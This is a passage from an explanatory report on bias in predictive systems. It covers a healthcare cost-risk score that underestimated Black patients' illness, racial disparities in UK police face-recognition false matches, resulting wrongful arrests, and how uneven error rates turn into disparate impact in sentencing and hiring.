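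The commercial program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

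Cost was a poor substitute for illness because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. The program didn't use race as an input, but by predicting costs accurately it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

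Error Profiling would have missed this disparity if the developer had supplied costs as the true outcome, but the disparity would have been obvious if the developer had used the number of chronic conditions instead. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. That loss matters little if the programme exists to help sick people, but more if its main purpose is to save money.

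Doctors corrected only a small part of the score's bias. They made the final decision about many patients, and 19.2% of the people they enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions. A developer therefore can't assume that human review will fix a biased score.

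A small sample may be enough to compare possible outcomes for a model to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity method on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with three candidate outcomes: chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. The study reports that the method could identify the outcome that minimised this kind of bias. But someone still has to think of a better outcome and collect data on it. Tramèr and colleagues' predictor might need the same check, because people who struggle to reach a hospital may make few visits even when they are very ill.

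### Errors in face recognition

The correct answer is more reliable in face recognition, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project drew attention to bias in face analysis software and prompted the US standards institute, NIST, to test face recognition for differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Large differences have since been found in software that police were still using in 2025.

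British police can compare a photo of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's search software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. One of its measures was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match even though the person isn't in the database.

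Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at a lower setting, where the software accepts weaker resemblances as matches, this rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. In 10,000 such searches for each group, we would expect about 4 false matches for white people and 550 for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

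Differences in base rates do little to justify these errors. Reoffending depends on future events that no program can fully predict, but a program can in principle learn to tell two people's faces apart very reliably. Such a program would come close to perfect prediction, a case in which Kleinberg and colleagues found no conflict between fairness criteria.

If the software tends to score photos of two different Black women as more similar than photos of two different white men, using one match threshold for everyone will produce more false matches for Black women. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more real ones. Liberty Investigates reports in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied against a measure that addressed the bias because it produced fewer potential suspects. Having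 fewer suspects isn't necessarily a loss, since some of those no longer flagged would have been false matches.

The government has played down how often the problem arises. In February 2026 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the laboratory had found it in "a limited set of circumstances" (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026). The disparity at the lower setting does not show what happens at stricter ones, so its practical importance depends on which setting police use.

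The tested software is also not the best available. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That is encouraging, but a small test could miss a real difference. If 500 searches for Black women produced no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 15 times the old software's rate for white people. An equivalence test would give more reassurance because it requires evidence that the gap is small.

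An error test is also of limited use if its results don't reach the people responsible for oversight. Documents seen by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian show that the bias had been known for more than a year. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only the week before its public response in December 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) expressed disappointment at this, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

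### How errors lead to a disparate impact

A false match harms someone only if it affects what people do next. An officer might reject it after looking at the photos, or it might lead to an arrest. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that British police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence that the database's errors had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design".

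At least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to false face recognition matches by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often such arrests happen, and other cases may never have become public.

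The same source describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Staff confronted customers after false matches and banned some of them. False positive rates were higher in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, so customers there were exposed to more of this harm. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

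Chouldechova worked out how this happens when a court gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high risk score. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the average sentences of Black and white defendants is:

Difference = (longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If a court gave six months to defendants with high risk scores and one month to those with low scores, then at the false positive rates in ProPublica's data, Black defendants who will not reoffend would serve about 1.1 months more on average than white ones. If the court ignored the scores, the difference would be zero, even though the scores' error rates would be the same. If a high score led to useful support instead of a longer sentence, Black defendants who will not reoffend would get more help on average than white ones.

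Errors can also be uneven when overall selection rates are equal. The next table compares a hiring program that makes more mistakes about women with one that is equally accurate for both sexes but has fewer qualified women to choose from.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Program with uneven errors** | | |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
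| All selected | 50% | 50% |
| **Program with equal error rates** | | |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 75 of 750 |
| All selected | 45% | 27.5% |

The first program selects men and women at the same rate, so a comparison of all applicants shows no disparate impact. But the program rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. A court that compared only qualified applicants would find selection rates of 60% for women and 80% for men, a ratio of 0.75.

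The second program has equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women, but women's overall selection rate is 61% of men's, which could support the first step of a disparate-impact claim. A developer would need to test selection rates to find this disparity and error rates to find the first program's mistakes about qualified women.
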